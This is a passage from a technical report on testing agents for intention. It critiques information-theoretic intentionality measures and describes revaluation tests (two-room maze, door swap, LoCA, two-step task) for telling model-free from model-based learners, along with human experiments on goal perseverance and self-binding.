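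The lamp example allows a partial check of whether the predictions follow from the formulas. The copying agent scores as expected for a reactive agent on all four measures. The random agent matches the predictions for conflict, memory and complexity, but not the prediction of "low" endogeny. No single event predicts its presses, so it fully meets the requirement for endogeny.

Perhaps "low" refers to the number of bits the formula gives. That would fit the random agent. But the prediction for reactive agents is also "low", and the copying agent's value of 1 bit would be high. Worse, "high" for model-based agents would mean that single events strongly predict their actions, the opposite of what the definition requires. Neither reading makes the whole row agree with the formula.

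This is probably because endogeny is supposed to mean that an action comes from the agent, while the formula checks only that it does not come from a single event. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* raises a similar objection to neuroscientific accounts of voluntary action, which concentrate on what a voluntary action is not and so leave its source underspecified. Freedom from outside influence does not show that an action comes from the agent, since a coin toss is also free of outside influence. One repair would be to credit an agent with endogeny only if its own past helps to predict its actions. This would exclude the random agent but not the repeating one.

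The comparing agent is a second exception. It is reactive, so it is predicted to have low endogeny and low complexity, but it passes the endogeny test and has the highest synergy possible with two buttons. A single logic gate can do what it does. Synergy therefore depends on the rule that links events to actions, and a reactive agent's rule can combine any number of events.

The prediction that model-free agents will score "medium" and model-based agents "high" cannot hold for a Q-learner and a planner that have settled on the same policy. It can hold only where their policies still differ after training, because the measures do not suit an agent that is still learning.

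### Conflict and synergy compete for the same bits

There is also a tension within the definition. The entropy of an action divides exactly into the part that the events explain and the part that they leave open:

H(A) = I(E; A) + H(A | E)

The last term is conflict. Synergy is part of the information that the events provide, so it cannot exceed I(E; A). If the tester calculates both measures from the same events, it follows that

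conflict + synergy ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂(number of actions)

With two buttons, the total is at most 1 bit. The random agent has 1 bit of conflict and no synergy, while the comparing agent has no conflict and 1 bit of synergy. If the comparing agent pressed the wrong button one time in ten, its conflict would rise to 0.47 bits and its synergy would fall to 0.53 bits. These mistakes alone would make it look more intentional on one measure and less intentional on the other.

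The formulas as Pandžić and colleagues write them can avoid this problem because they use different events. Conflict depends only on events in the latest step, while synergy also uses events from all earlier steps. Consider an agent that presses left whenever lamp 1 has just changed. The current state of the lamps leaves its press completely uncertain, so its conflict is 1 bit. The current and previous states of lamp 1 together determine the press, although neither does so alone, so its synergy is also 1 bit.

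This calculation needs a lot of data. Ten steps with two lamps contain 20 events, which can combine in as many ways as ten steps with four actions, so a short record would again inflate the estimate. In practice, the tester can include only a few past steps when calculating synergy, and has to check that the agent's memory does not reach back further.

The requirement of high conflict is also a problem on the board. A Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that prescribes one fixed step in each cell. A planner that follows such a policy has a conflict of 0 if the tester logs the cell, although model-based agents are predicted to have "medium" conflict. A planner's conflict rises above 0 only if it chooses at random between equally good steps, or if its choice depends on something missing from the log, such as which of two rewards it has decided to pursue.

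It seems odd to count an agent as less intentional because it reliably takes the best step. A defender of the definition could answer that intention is easiest to recognise when the agent has a real choice, which is why the neuroscientists let their participants choose freely. On that view, the single-reward board is a poor place to measure conflict. Testers should use tasks with several equally good routes or goals, and interpret a low score on any other task with caution.

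### The choice of events changes the score

Suppose the tester adds a third lamp to the task, which lights up whenever the first two differ. The comparing agent keeps its rule and presses the same buttons. But the third lamp predicts every press on its own, so the endogeny formula gives 1 bit and the synergy drops to 0. Griffith and Koch use a similar example to show that an additional predictor can remove synergy, which is the correct result for their purposes. The same behaviour can therefore look to the tester like a response to a complex pattern or a reaction to a single event, depending on what is in the log.

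On the board, a tester could likewise log "B1" as one event or as two, column B and row 1. Synergy within a step is possible only when the step has at least two events to combine, so if "B1" is logged as the step's only event, that synergy is 0 for every agent.

Pandžić and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, which they say they have no answer to. Their measures require the tester to separate actions from environment in advance, and this already requires some knowledge of how the two interact. A practical precaution is to fix the list of events before the test, for example one event per sensor, and use the same list for every agent.

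How often events change also matters. Suppose lamp 1 switches in only one step in ten instead of changing at random. The copying agent's presses now match the previous press nine times in ten, so its measured memory is 0.53 bits, the same as the repeating agent's, although it remembers nothing and the pattern comes from the lamp. Pandžić and colleagues give this possibility as a reason for including endogeny. Endogeny does help here, because lamp 1 still adds 0.47 bits of information about the next press when the previous press is known.

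Endogeny helps less when the lamp switches less often. If lamp 1 switches in one step out of a hundred, the copying agent's memory rises to 0.92 bits, while the endogeny formula gives only 0.08 bits. The previous press almost always reveals the lamp's state, so seeing the lamp adds very little information. A purely reactive agent can therefore score high on memory and nearly pass on endogeny, but it still fails on conflict and synergy, which are both 0.

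A better check on memory is to measure how much information past actions add when the events are already known. They add 0 bits for the copying agent, however slowly the lamp changes, and 0.53 bits for the repeating agent. *Autonomy* (2008), which Pandžić and colleagues follow in using conditional mutual information, takes this approach in its first measure, which conditions on the history of the environment.

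### A device without a goal that passes all four measures

The four agents in the lamp task each fail somewhere, but a simple device can combine their strengths. It has four buttons, in an upper and a lower row with a left and a right button in each. The device alternates between the rows, and within each row it presses the left button only when the lamps differ. Both lamps change at random, as in the original task.

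In a long record, the device presses each of the four buttons equally often, so its presses have an entropy of 2 bits. One bit is the row and the other is the side. The measures come out as follows:

- Conflict is 1 bit. The lamps determine the side but say nothing about the row.
- Memory is 1 bit. The last press reveals the next row but says nothing about the next side.
- The endogeny formula gives 0 for each lamp, because neither lamp alone predicts the side and neither has any bearing on the row.
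- Synergy is 1 bit, because the lamps together determine the side.

These scores satisfy all four requirements. Conflict and synergy add up to 2 bits, the most that four actions allow, and the events carry no information about the presses apart from the synergy. Yet anyone could build the device from an XOR gate and a circuit that flips between two states. It has no reward, and its presses aren't supposed to bring about any outcome. If the buttons were connected to nothing, it would keep pressing them in the same way.

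The device passes because the definition relies on memory, which is a poor substitute for a goal. Pandžić and colleagues describe memory as a proxy for goal-oriented sequences of actions, which they regard as the most important marker of intention. But past actions predict later ones in any regular sequence, whether or not it serves a goal. The definition also does not require the different scores to come from the same choice. In the device, the clock supplies the memory and the conflict, while an unrelated mechanism, the lamps, supplies the synergy.

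In one of the proposal's two replies relevant to this case, Pandžić and colleagues stress that none of the five features is sufficient on its own. This deals with the random agent, which passes on conflict and endogeny but fails on memory and synergy. The device passes on all four, so the reply does not cover it.

The stronger reply is that the definition has a fifth dimension, cognitive control, and that the plan is to combine the four structural measures with tests that use distracting events. In the lamp task, neither lamp on its own makes any press less likely, so the device scores 0 on local misinformation and the complete definition excludes it. But an agent with a goal would also score 0 if neither lamp on its own affected what it pressed. To tell such an agent from the device, the tester has to add events that could draw the agent away from its goal.

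## Telling model-free from model-based agents by changing the task

An agent that acts for an outcome should choose differently once that outcome loses its value or a different action leads to it. A revaluation test makes one of these changes and checks whether the agent immediately adjusts its earlier choices. The test is most useful for telling model-free from model-based agents, since both may have learned the same policy for a task they have mastered.

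### A maze with two rooms

Suppose a maze has a start and two rooms. From the start, the agent steps left or right into a room and collects the reward there, and the round ends. The reward is 10 in the left room and 5 in the right room, and the discount factor is 1. After training, a Q-learner has the entries Q(start, left) = 10 and Q(start, right) = 5. A planner has learned where each step leads and the reward in each room, and both agents go left every time.

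The tester now lowers the reward in the left room to 2 and repeatedly places the agent directly in that room until its estimate of the room's value settles at 2. The agent never visits the start during this phase. The tester then returns the agent to the start and records its first choice.

The planner works out that left leads to a room that pays 2 and right to a room that pays 5, so it goes right. The Q-learner goes left. Its time in the left room changed only the entry for collecting the reward there. Q(start, left) is still 10, because the agent corrects that entry only when it takes that step. With a learning rate of 0.5, the next two trips change it as follows:

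10 + 0.5 × (2 − 10) = 6

6 + 0.5 × (2 − 6) = 4

After one trip, the agent's entry for left is 6 and its entry for right is 5, so it goes left again. After the second trip, the entry for left is below 5, so the agent switches to right.

The placements are repeated so that both agents' estimates of the room's reward settle at 2. After a single placement, the Q-learner's estimate would be 6, and it would then make three trips to the left instead of two, with its entry for going left falling to 8, 6 and 4.5. The planner might also fail the test. If its estimate also moves halfway towards each new reward, it would expect 6 from the left room and have good reason to go there. Once both estimates have settled, the agents have the same information about the room and differ only in whether they use it at the start.

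Only the first choice is reliable evidence, because every later one follows a fresh trip from the start. A random agent will go right on its first choice half the time, so the tester should train several copies of each agent with different random seeds. Ten random agents would all go right only once in 1,024 tests. The tester should also place some trained agents in the left room without changing its reward. If these also go right, the agents are reacting to the placement and not to the lower reward.

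### Swapping the doors

A planner stores single steps and chains them together when it has to choose, while a Q-learner stores only the total that each choice is worth. An agent can also store a forecast of the places it will visit after each choice. This forecast is the successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. The agent combines it with what it has learned about the reward in each place:

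Q(a) = Σ M(a, s′) w(s′)

Here M(a, s′) is the number of visits to place s′ that the agent expects after choosing a at the start, with later visits discounted, and w(s′) is the reward it expects there. In the two-room maze, the agent expects choosing "left" to lead to one visit to the left room and none to the right room, so left is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 10. When the left room drops to 2, the agent corrects w for that room during the placements. Back at the start, left is worth 1 × 2 = 2, so the agent immediately goes right, as a planner would, and this test can't distinguish the two.

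The tester can tell them apart by restoring the rewards of 10 and 5 and changing where the doors lead. The maze needs a corridor between the start and each room, so that the agent can learn where a door leads without setting out from the start. At first the left corridor leads to the room with the reward of 10, and the right to the room with the reward of 5. The tester then swaps where the doors lead and places the agent in each corridor until it has learned where that corridor now leads.

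Back at the start, the planner combines what it has learned about each step. Going right leads to the right corridor, which now leads to the room with a reward of 10, so it goes right. The agent with the successor representation goes left. It has corrected its forecasts for the corridors, but its forecast for going left from the start still includes a visit to that room, and it revises that forecast only when it sets out from the start.

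| Agent | First choice after the left room drops to 2 | First choice after the door swap |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | right | left (wrong) |
| Planner | right | right |

The number of wrong trips is a poor measure of how far an agent is from planning. When the reward changes in the maze with corridors, the Q-learner makes four wrong trips instead of two, because the lower value has to pass through one more entry. After the door swap, it may never switch to the right. Each trip to the left now brings 5, so the value of left falls from 10 to 7.5, 6.25 and 5.63, but never below the 5 that the agent still expects on the right. The same is true of the successor representation, and both agents will discover the 10 on the right only if they sometimes take a random step.

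In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017), Russek, Momennejad and colleagues simulated both kinds of change on larger grids. In one simulation, an agent explored a maze at random and was then placed repeatedly at a spot with a new reward. When returned to the usual start, an agent with a successor representation immediately took the shortest path to the reward, while a simpler model-free learner had learned nothing about how to get there. In the other, the researchers blocked a corridor and let the agent discover the barrier only from the neighbouring cell. Back at the start, the agent with the successor representation headed for the barrier instead of taking the detour. Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that let a failing algorithm pass, so learning speed does not explain the difference.

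The successor representation can also fail when only rewards change, because it predicts where the agent will go if it keeps behaving as before. Suppose the right room has two trays, with rewards of 5 and 1, and the agent has always taken the 5. The tester raises the other tray to 20 and lets the agent discover this inside the room. The forecast for "right" still includes a visit to the old tray and none to the new one, so the agent values right at 5 and goes left for 10. A planner would go right for 20. To rule out a successor representation, the tester therefore needs to swap the doors or change a reward so that a formerly neglected action becomes worthwhile.

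People do not always pass these tests either. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment much like the maze, in which participants learned two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They next saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third images swapped, and then chose between the two opening images. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, the psychologist Ida Momennejad and colleagues showed that people have difficulty when the transitions change, as a successor representation would predict.

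### From rats to machine agents

These tests come from a long argument about whether animals only repeat actions that were rewarded. Around 1930, the psychologist Edward Tolman let rats explore a maze without food. When he later put food at the end, the rats soon ran there with few errors, which suggested that they had learned the layout before there was any reward. Tolman called this latent learning, and it would be hard to explain if rats learned like the Q-learner on the board, whose estimates spread back from the reward by one cell per round.

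Outcome devaluation, which the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed with rats in the early 1980s, is closer to the two-room maze. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to press two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavour. Away from the levers, the experimenter pairs one flavour with illness. The rat then gets access to the levers again, but neither delivers food. If it presses the lever for the flavour paired with illness less than the other, it must have learned which flavour each lever delivers. A rat that had only learned how much reward each lever gave would have no reason to prefer either.

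Withholding the food stops the rat from learning about the levers afresh during the test. The tester in the maze relies on the first choice for a similar reason. The second lever is a control. With only one lever, a rat might press less because it felt unwell or noticed the missing food, not because of the flavour.

Psychologists call behaviour that passes this test goal-directed and behaviour that fails it habitual. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post that links these terms to machine learning, quotes a textbook's summary of the contrast, in which antecedent stimuli control habits and consequences control goal-directed behaviour. Akam and colleagues report that an animal's newly learned actions are sensitive to devaluation but can lose this sensitivity after extensive training. A test result therefore applies to an agent at a particular stage of training, and a tester should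 repeat the test as training continues.

People also show latent learning, though it sometimes guides their choices only briefly. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment in which participants first learned where their choices led and only then were told what each end point was worth. Their first choices after that combined the two kinds of information well, which required a model, but the model's influence soon declined steeply.

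### The LoCA test

Van Seijen and colleagues turned the same idea into a test for machine agents, called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Around T1 is a zone that an agent can enter but not leave. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains from starting points everywhere. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so the best policy heads for T1 from most places.
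2. The payment at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every round inside the zone around T1 and experiences nothing else.
3. The agent trains everywhere again with the new payments. At regular intervals the researchers pause its learning, start it about halfway between the end points and record how often it reaches T2 in time.

The phase spent near T1 does the same job as the placements in the left room. An agent that uses the new payment everywhere will head for T2 from the very beginning of phase 3. Van Seijen and colleagues score the rest by their regret:

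regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of successful rounds in evaluation i, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that failed completely for 10,000 steps and then always succeeded would have a regret of about 10,000. On the grid of 25 by 4 cells, the results were:

| Agent | Regret in thousands of steps |
|---|---:|
| Q-learning | 39.5 |
| Sarsa | 14.9 |
| Sarsa, learning at a tenth of the speed | 134.8 |
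| Full planner | 0 |
| Full planner, learning at a tenth of the speed | 0 |
| Planner that updates only the value of its current cell | 1.7 |

Slow learning greatly lowered Sarsa's score but did not affect the full planner's, because phases 1 and 2 lasted long enough for the planner's model to become accurate. The test therefore distinguishes planning from quick learning.

Having a model did not guarantee low regret. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested agents whose models predicted several steps ahead at once. Regret was 1.7 thousand with a one-step model, 24.9 thousand with a two-step model and 34.8 thousand with a five-step model. A prediction of where the agent will be in five steps depends on what it does in the meantime, and these models had learned from an agent heading to T1. The successor representation has the same weakness.

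Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a planning program that had reached top scores on Atari games, on a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Its best regret was 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, so it came closer to ideal planning, but it still had to relearn part of a simple task. Another model-based agent, PlaNet, never mastered the original task, so the researchers gave it no score.

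Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, argue that a regret above 0 reveals little about planning, because the agent can experience the whole environment again in phase 3. Any competent learner will eventually recover, and will do so sooner if it explores well. They therefore made the test pass-or-fail. An agent passes if, after training only near T1 in phase 2, it earns close to the maximum from starting points throughout the environment. An agent that did not master phase 1 neither passes nor fails.

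On a grid with random disturbances, Wan and colleagues compared three simple model-based agents that had learned phase 1 about equally fast. The only one that passed used its one-step model after each move to update the value of a randomly chosen cell, so the lower reward at T1 eventually affected its values across the whole grid. The second agent failed because it updated only the cell it was in, and during phase 2 it was always near T1. The third failed because its two-step model still assumed the old policy.

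Sarsa did not change its route, yet it earned more in phase 2 than the two model-based agents that failed. It kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. A tester who looked only at reward would have ranked Sarsa as the more adaptable agent, so the log also needs to show where each agent went.

PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn neural-network models of their environment from images, mastered a task with a two-jointed arm and two targets, but both failed the test. They failed because of the replay buffer, the store of past experience they trained on. When the buffer kept its old contents, outdated records of T1 giving a reward of 4 mixed with the new ones, and DreamerV2 kept overestimating T1. When the researchers emptied the buffer, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly but forgot the value of the rest of the environment.

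A year later, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. When their buffer receives a new record, it discards the oldest records from nearby states only. This removes the outdated rewards at T1 but keeps the records of distant states. With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both passed. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, compared with about 2.5 when it used a large ordinary buffer.

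The experiments were limited because they changed only rewards, with nothing like the door swap, and because the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. On a small grid, two agents with large ordinary buffers came close to the best possible return early in phase 2, then got worse as new records pushed out the old ones. They could have passed or failed a single evaluation, depending on when it was run.

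Later work has kept looking for better models. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tests PlaNet and Dreamer on LoCA with separate models for different parts of the environment, and presents this as another way to make such agents adaptive. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that Dreamer cannot always adjust quickly, and proposes a model made of symbolic rules that the agent can revise after a single observation. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent with a learned model needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to one isolated change in how a real scale car handled. This confirms that an agent can have a model and still adapt slowly, although the experiment was not a LoCA test because the agent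 could practise under the new conditions.

### The two-step task

A revaluation test gives one informative choice per trained agent, while the two-step task gives one on nearly every trial. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the task for people and described it in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). The participant first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while B does the reverse. In each state the participant makes another choice, which may earn money. The chances of a payment drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

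As on the recurrent agent's two-stage task, the most informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. If A leads to b by a rare transition and b gives a reward, someone who repeats rewarded choices will choose A again, while a planner will tend to switch to B.

A simplified version with a single action in each state gives concrete predictions. Suppose the agent values everything at 0.5 before the trial and has a learning rate of 0.5. It picks A over B with probability

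p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(Q(A) − Q(B))))

A model-free agent that credits the reward directly to its first choice raises Q(A) from 0.5 to 0.75 after a reward and lowers it to 0.25 otherwise. The transition makes no difference. A model-based agent updates the value of the state it reached and recalculates both options. After a reward in b, that state is worth 0.75, so A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B is worth 0.675. The probabilities of repeating the first choice, known as stay probabilities, come out as follows:

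| Previous trial | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common transition, reward | 78% | 62% |
| Rare transition, reward | 78% | 38% |
| Common transition, no reward | 22% | 38% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 22% | 62% |

The learning rate and the choice rule affect the exact percentages but not the pattern. Only the reward matters for the model-free agent, while for the model-based agent a rare transition reverses the reward's effect.

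Daw and colleagues' 17 participants showed a mixture of model-free and model-based behaviour. They tended to repeat rewarded choices, but less so after rare transitions. In a model that combined the two strategies, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based, though individuals varied.

### How model-free agents imitate the pattern

Akam and colleagues simulated agents of known type on the task and found that some model-free ones produced the planner's pattern. Their version had a single action in each state and common transitions on 80% of trials. The reward probabilities were 80% in one state and 20% in the other, and they swapped from time to time.

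Even the ordinary model-free agent appeared to take account of transitions here, because of what it had learned before the trial. Suppose a is currently the better state. Choosing A then gives a common transition with a reward on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials, while choosing B gives one on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. Rewarded common transitions therefore mostly follow good choices. The agent usually makes a good choice when it already values that option highly, so it will probably repeat the choice whatever happens. A rare transition with a reward is four times as likely after a bad choice as after a good one. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by adding the agent's tendency to repeat correct choices to the statistical analysis.

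That correction does not work for an agent that treats the previous trial as a cue. Such an agent can learn four fixed responses by model-free means: after a reward in a, choose A; after a reward in b, choose B; after no reward in a, choose B; after no reward in b, choose A. For example, if it chose A, landed in b by a rare transition and got a reward, it switches to B. If it got no reward, it stays with A. These responses match the model-based pattern in all four rows of the table, though the agent never considers where A or B will lead.

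A tester can expose this agent by looking further back, because its choices depend only on the last trial, while a planner's depend on several earlier trials, with gradually less weight on older ones. Akam and colleagues also simulated a subtler agent that keeps a running estimate of which state is better and has a fixed choice for each case. Its choices depended on earlier trials much as a planner's do. They could tell the two apart only by fitting a model of each agent to the choices and comparing how probable each model made them. This method works only if the tester has thought of the right alternative to fit.

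The original task also gives agents little reason to plan. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, a model-free agent got a reward on 55.8% of trials and a model-based agent on 55.7%, compared with 50% by chance. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning does not improve performance on this task. A machine agent trained for reward could therefore fail to show the planner's pattern because planning brings it no extra reward. In the simplified version of the task, planning raised the reward rate from 59.4% to 64.9%.

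A better version occasionally reverses the transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to b. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* introduces such reversals to stop animals from relying on fixed links between where they found a reward and what they choose next. After a reversal, an agent that follows the rule "reward in a, so choose A" will mostly end up in b, while a planner only has to update its model. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses reversals signalled by a cue. A machine agent should not encounter reversals during training, just as it should not encounter any other change saved for the test.

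Imitation of this kind could also explain why the recurrent agent in *Learning to reinforcement learn* chose like a planner after model-free training. Its network could have learned to plan, or to track the better state and respond accordingly, like Akam and colleagues' subtler agent, and we can't tell which from its stay probabilities alone.

### Model-free training can produce planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence of planning inside the network of an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. The agent was trained with a model-free method and was not given a model of the game. The researchers decoded plans from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly, so the plans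 were guiding its moves. The planning resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards at the same time.

This agent also did better when it had more time to compute before acting, which a tester can check without examining the network's internals. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) treats the same improvement as a sign of implicit planning, meaning planning-like behaviour without an explicit model or planning procedure. An agent that looks up its actions in a finished Q-table gains nothing from extra time. The check is only suggestive, since extra computation could also help a network interpret a complicated image.

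The evidence for planning in Simmons-Edler and colleagues' foraging agents is weaker. These agents chose sensibly among remembered food patches, preferring those they had visited recently and those where they had seen more food, and avoiding those with more predators. The researchers could also use the network's activity to predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance. But an agent that follows a regular route out of habit is predictable too, and the researchers did not alter the activity to see whether the route changed. The predictions also beat chance only when training included an extra objective that rewarded the network for tracking its own position.

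In a 2026 summary of the work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that implicit planning is very difficult to recognise from behaviour alone. An agent on its way to food might be following a planned route, deciding step by step from memory, or applying a simple rule. A revaluation test would narrow down these possibilities, for instance by showing the agent that a remembered patch no longer has food and checking whether it drops the patch from its next tour.

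Model-free training doesn't reliably lead to such orderly foraging either. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), an agent trained with PPO, the model-free method Simmons-Edler and colleagues also used, wandered about, while DreamerV2 foraged almost optimally. The tasks differed, so the two results don't conflict, but they show that the name of the training method is a poor guide to how an agent will behave.

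### What a revaluation test identifies

The results do not match the usual labels of model-free and model-based. MuZero and DreamerV2 have models but did not adapt as planners should, while the recurrent agent on the two-stage task was trained model-free and did adapt that way. A revaluation test shows whether an agent can apply something it has learned in one place to a choice it makes in another, without first travelling from one to the other, but it does not show how the agent acquired this ability.

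Even a Q-learner can pass if it stores past steps and has time to replay them. Suppose it has stored the step "start, left, left room" and replays it while the tester keeps it in the left room. Two replays take Q(start, left) from 10 to 6 to 4, as two real trips would, and the agent then goes right on its first choice. Some researchers would call this planning, since the stored steps serve as a simple model. Russek and colleagues point out that enough replay between choices can match a planner's results, but that with too little time the agent falls back to ordinary Q-learning. A tester should therefore report how long each agent had between the change and the test, and whether it kept learning during that time.

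Reporting what the agent did is more informative than calling it model-based. The report "It adjusted its first choice when the reward changed, but not when the doors did" rules out an ordinary Q-learner without replay and points towards a successor representation. Readers can also see from it when the agent is likely to go wrong. Van Seijen and colleagues similarly warn that agents vary in so many ways that a two-way label can stop being useful.

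A pass is evidence that the agent's choice depends on the outcome's current value, which was not true of the device with four buttons. Whether an agent must be able to plan to have intentions is a separate question. A pass also does not show commitment, since the planner in the maze abandons the left room as soon as the right one looks better.

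## Testing whether an agent sticks to a chosen goal

On a board with two equal rewards, a single push can make a pure reward-maximiser switch from one to the other, because it compares its options again at every step. Someone with an intention in Bratman's sense will sometimes keep pursuing the original goal even when switching would bring slightly more reward. A tester can therefore look for choices that bring no extra reward, or even reduce it, and that make sense only given an earlier decision.

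Cheng and colleagues looked for such choices in a 2023 study of people. Participants used the arrow keys to move a hungry character to one of two equally good restaurants on a 15-by-15 grid. The instructions, which never mentioned intentions, were to take as few steps as possible, and participants earned a bonus for efficient play.

The researchers ran a planner through the same games. It worked out the value of each action by value iteration and then chose by a softmax rule:

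p(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′))

This rule makes better actions more likely but still allows mistakes, which become rarer as β increases. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues give the settings in an early report on the project, *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*. The planner received a reward of 30 for reaching a restaurant and lost 1/30 for each step, with γ set to 0.9 and β to 2.5. It chose each action based only on its current cell.

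### Goal perseverance: pushing the agent towards the other goal

Goal perseverance means continuing towards the first chosen goal after a disturbance has made another goal as good or better. In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds in which random pushes disturbed about one step in ten. The push in the last round only looked random. The program waited for the first step that took the character towards one restaurant and away from the other, then moved it one cell in the opposite direction.

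For example, a character stands in a corridor, six steps from restaurant A at the left end and six from restaurant B at the right end. It steps left, which should leave it five steps from A and seven from B. A push instead leaves it seven steps from A and five from B, so continuing to A now takes two more steps than switching to B.

Of the 50 participants, 35 still went to the restaurant they had first headed for, compared with none of the planner's 50 simulated runs. The planner's result was predictable. Ignoring further pushes and the tiny penalty for each step, B is worth 30 × 0.9⁴ = 19.7 at that point and A is worth 30 × 0.9⁶ = 15.9. With β at 2.5, the planner is about 11,000 times as likely to step towards B as towards A.

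The random pushes in the first nine rounds occasionally created the same situation. When a push left the original restaurant farther away than the other one, people kept to the original in 12 of 14 cases and the planner in 0 of 10. When a push left the two equally far away, people kept to the original in 30 of 41 cases and the planner in 26 of 52. In a second experiment, on maps with barriers, a deliberate push in the last round made the distances equal, and 19 of 20 people kept their goal, compared with 11 of 20 runs of the planner.

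People who took longer to show which goal they were heading for were also more likely to keep it. Each extra step before that point raised the odds of keeping the goal by about 22%, which fits the idea that a decision becomes firmer with deliberation.

Some of the effect probably comes from haste. In the early report, a pause of two or five seconds after each push cut perseverance from 70% to 30%, although each of these groups had only 20 people. Even with the pause, participants kept the worse goal far more often than the planner, which never did.

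A 2025 replication by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, tested whether company makes a difference. Each condition had 50 participants:

| Condition | Kept the original goal |
|---|---:|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Another person in the room, reading a book | 86% |
| Playing beside a planner that they took for a person | 88% |
| Playing beside a real person | 92% |

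Carelessness cannot explain even the lowest figure, because people playing alone ended at the worse restaurant only 1.8% of the time in the first nine rounds.

How much an observer adds is less certain, because the strength of the conclusion depends partly on which group of solo players serves as the comparison. The early report has the same figures of 86% with an observer and 88% with a planner playing alongside, but its solo players scored 70%. The observer's effect narrowly missed statistical significance against that baseline (p = 0.054) but was clear against the replication's 56%.

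### Self-binding: giving up a free choice

An agent on a grid with two goals shows self-binding when it takes a path that leads to only one of them, although an equally short path would keep both open. This is a milder version of what Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens later.

In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues placed barriers so that the character came to a crossroads with two such paths. The paths were equally long, so the planner had no preference between them. The 20 participants preferred the one-goal path, but only if they had walked for a while first. They took it 43% of the time when they started at the crossroads and 44% after one step, neither of which differed reliably from 50%. They took it 65% of the time after two steps, 86% after four and 80% after six.

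An online replication included control maps to test whether people simply preferred something about the shape of the crossroads. These maps kept the barriers in place but moved both goals slightly, so that each path led to both. After four steps, people took the one-goal path 64% of the time on the original maps. They took the corresponding path on the control maps 48% of the time, which was no different from chance. The effect was smaller than in the original experiment, but it depended on whether the path committed people to one goal.

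The replication also found the reverse preference in people who started at the crossroads. They took the one-goal path 34% of the time, compared with 45% for the corresponding path on the control maps. Cheng and colleagues call this commitment avoidance and suggest that people keep their options open until they have had time to decide.

### Temporal leap: choosing the goal after next

People also plan beyond their current goal. They may know that they will fly to Paris next summer without knowing what they will do next week. Cheng and colleagues use the term "temporal leap" for the corresponding effect in their game, where an agent commits to a later goal before reaching its current one.

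The test used a game like Pac-Man in which two dots were always on the board. When a player ate one, the other stayed where it was and a new dot appeared elsewhere. A player who had already planned to eat the remaining dot next should favour it over the new one. The 20 participants each played 315 rounds, in which the new dot could be up to five steps nearer or farther than the old one.

When the dots were equally far away, people chose the old one about 57% of the time. They chose the old dot in 17% of rounds when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but chose the new dot in only 4% when it was the one five steps farther away. They also set off sooner towards old dots, after 353 milliseconds on average compared with 405 for new ones. The planner showed no bias towards either dot.

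This is the weakest evidence of the three, because the old dot had been in view for longer. People might have favoured it because they had already worked out where it was, without having decided to go there. A better control would show the future dot early but keep it out of reach until the player had eaten the first one, so that both dots were equally familiar.

### Running the three tests on a learning agent

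A learning agent first has to master the task with both goals in view and in many different positions. The tester then freezes its policy and applies the three changes:

| Test | What the tester does | What to count | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal perseverance | Pushes the agent back after its first step towards one goal and away from the other | Runs that end at the first goal | Fresh starts in the cell where the push leaves the agent |
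| Self-binding | Puts a crossroads at least four steps from the start, with equally short paths to one goal or to both | Runs that take the one-goal path | The same barriers, with both paths leading to both goals |
| Temporal leap | Adds a new goal when the agent reaches one of two | Runs that go to the old goal next | The same layout, with both goals new |

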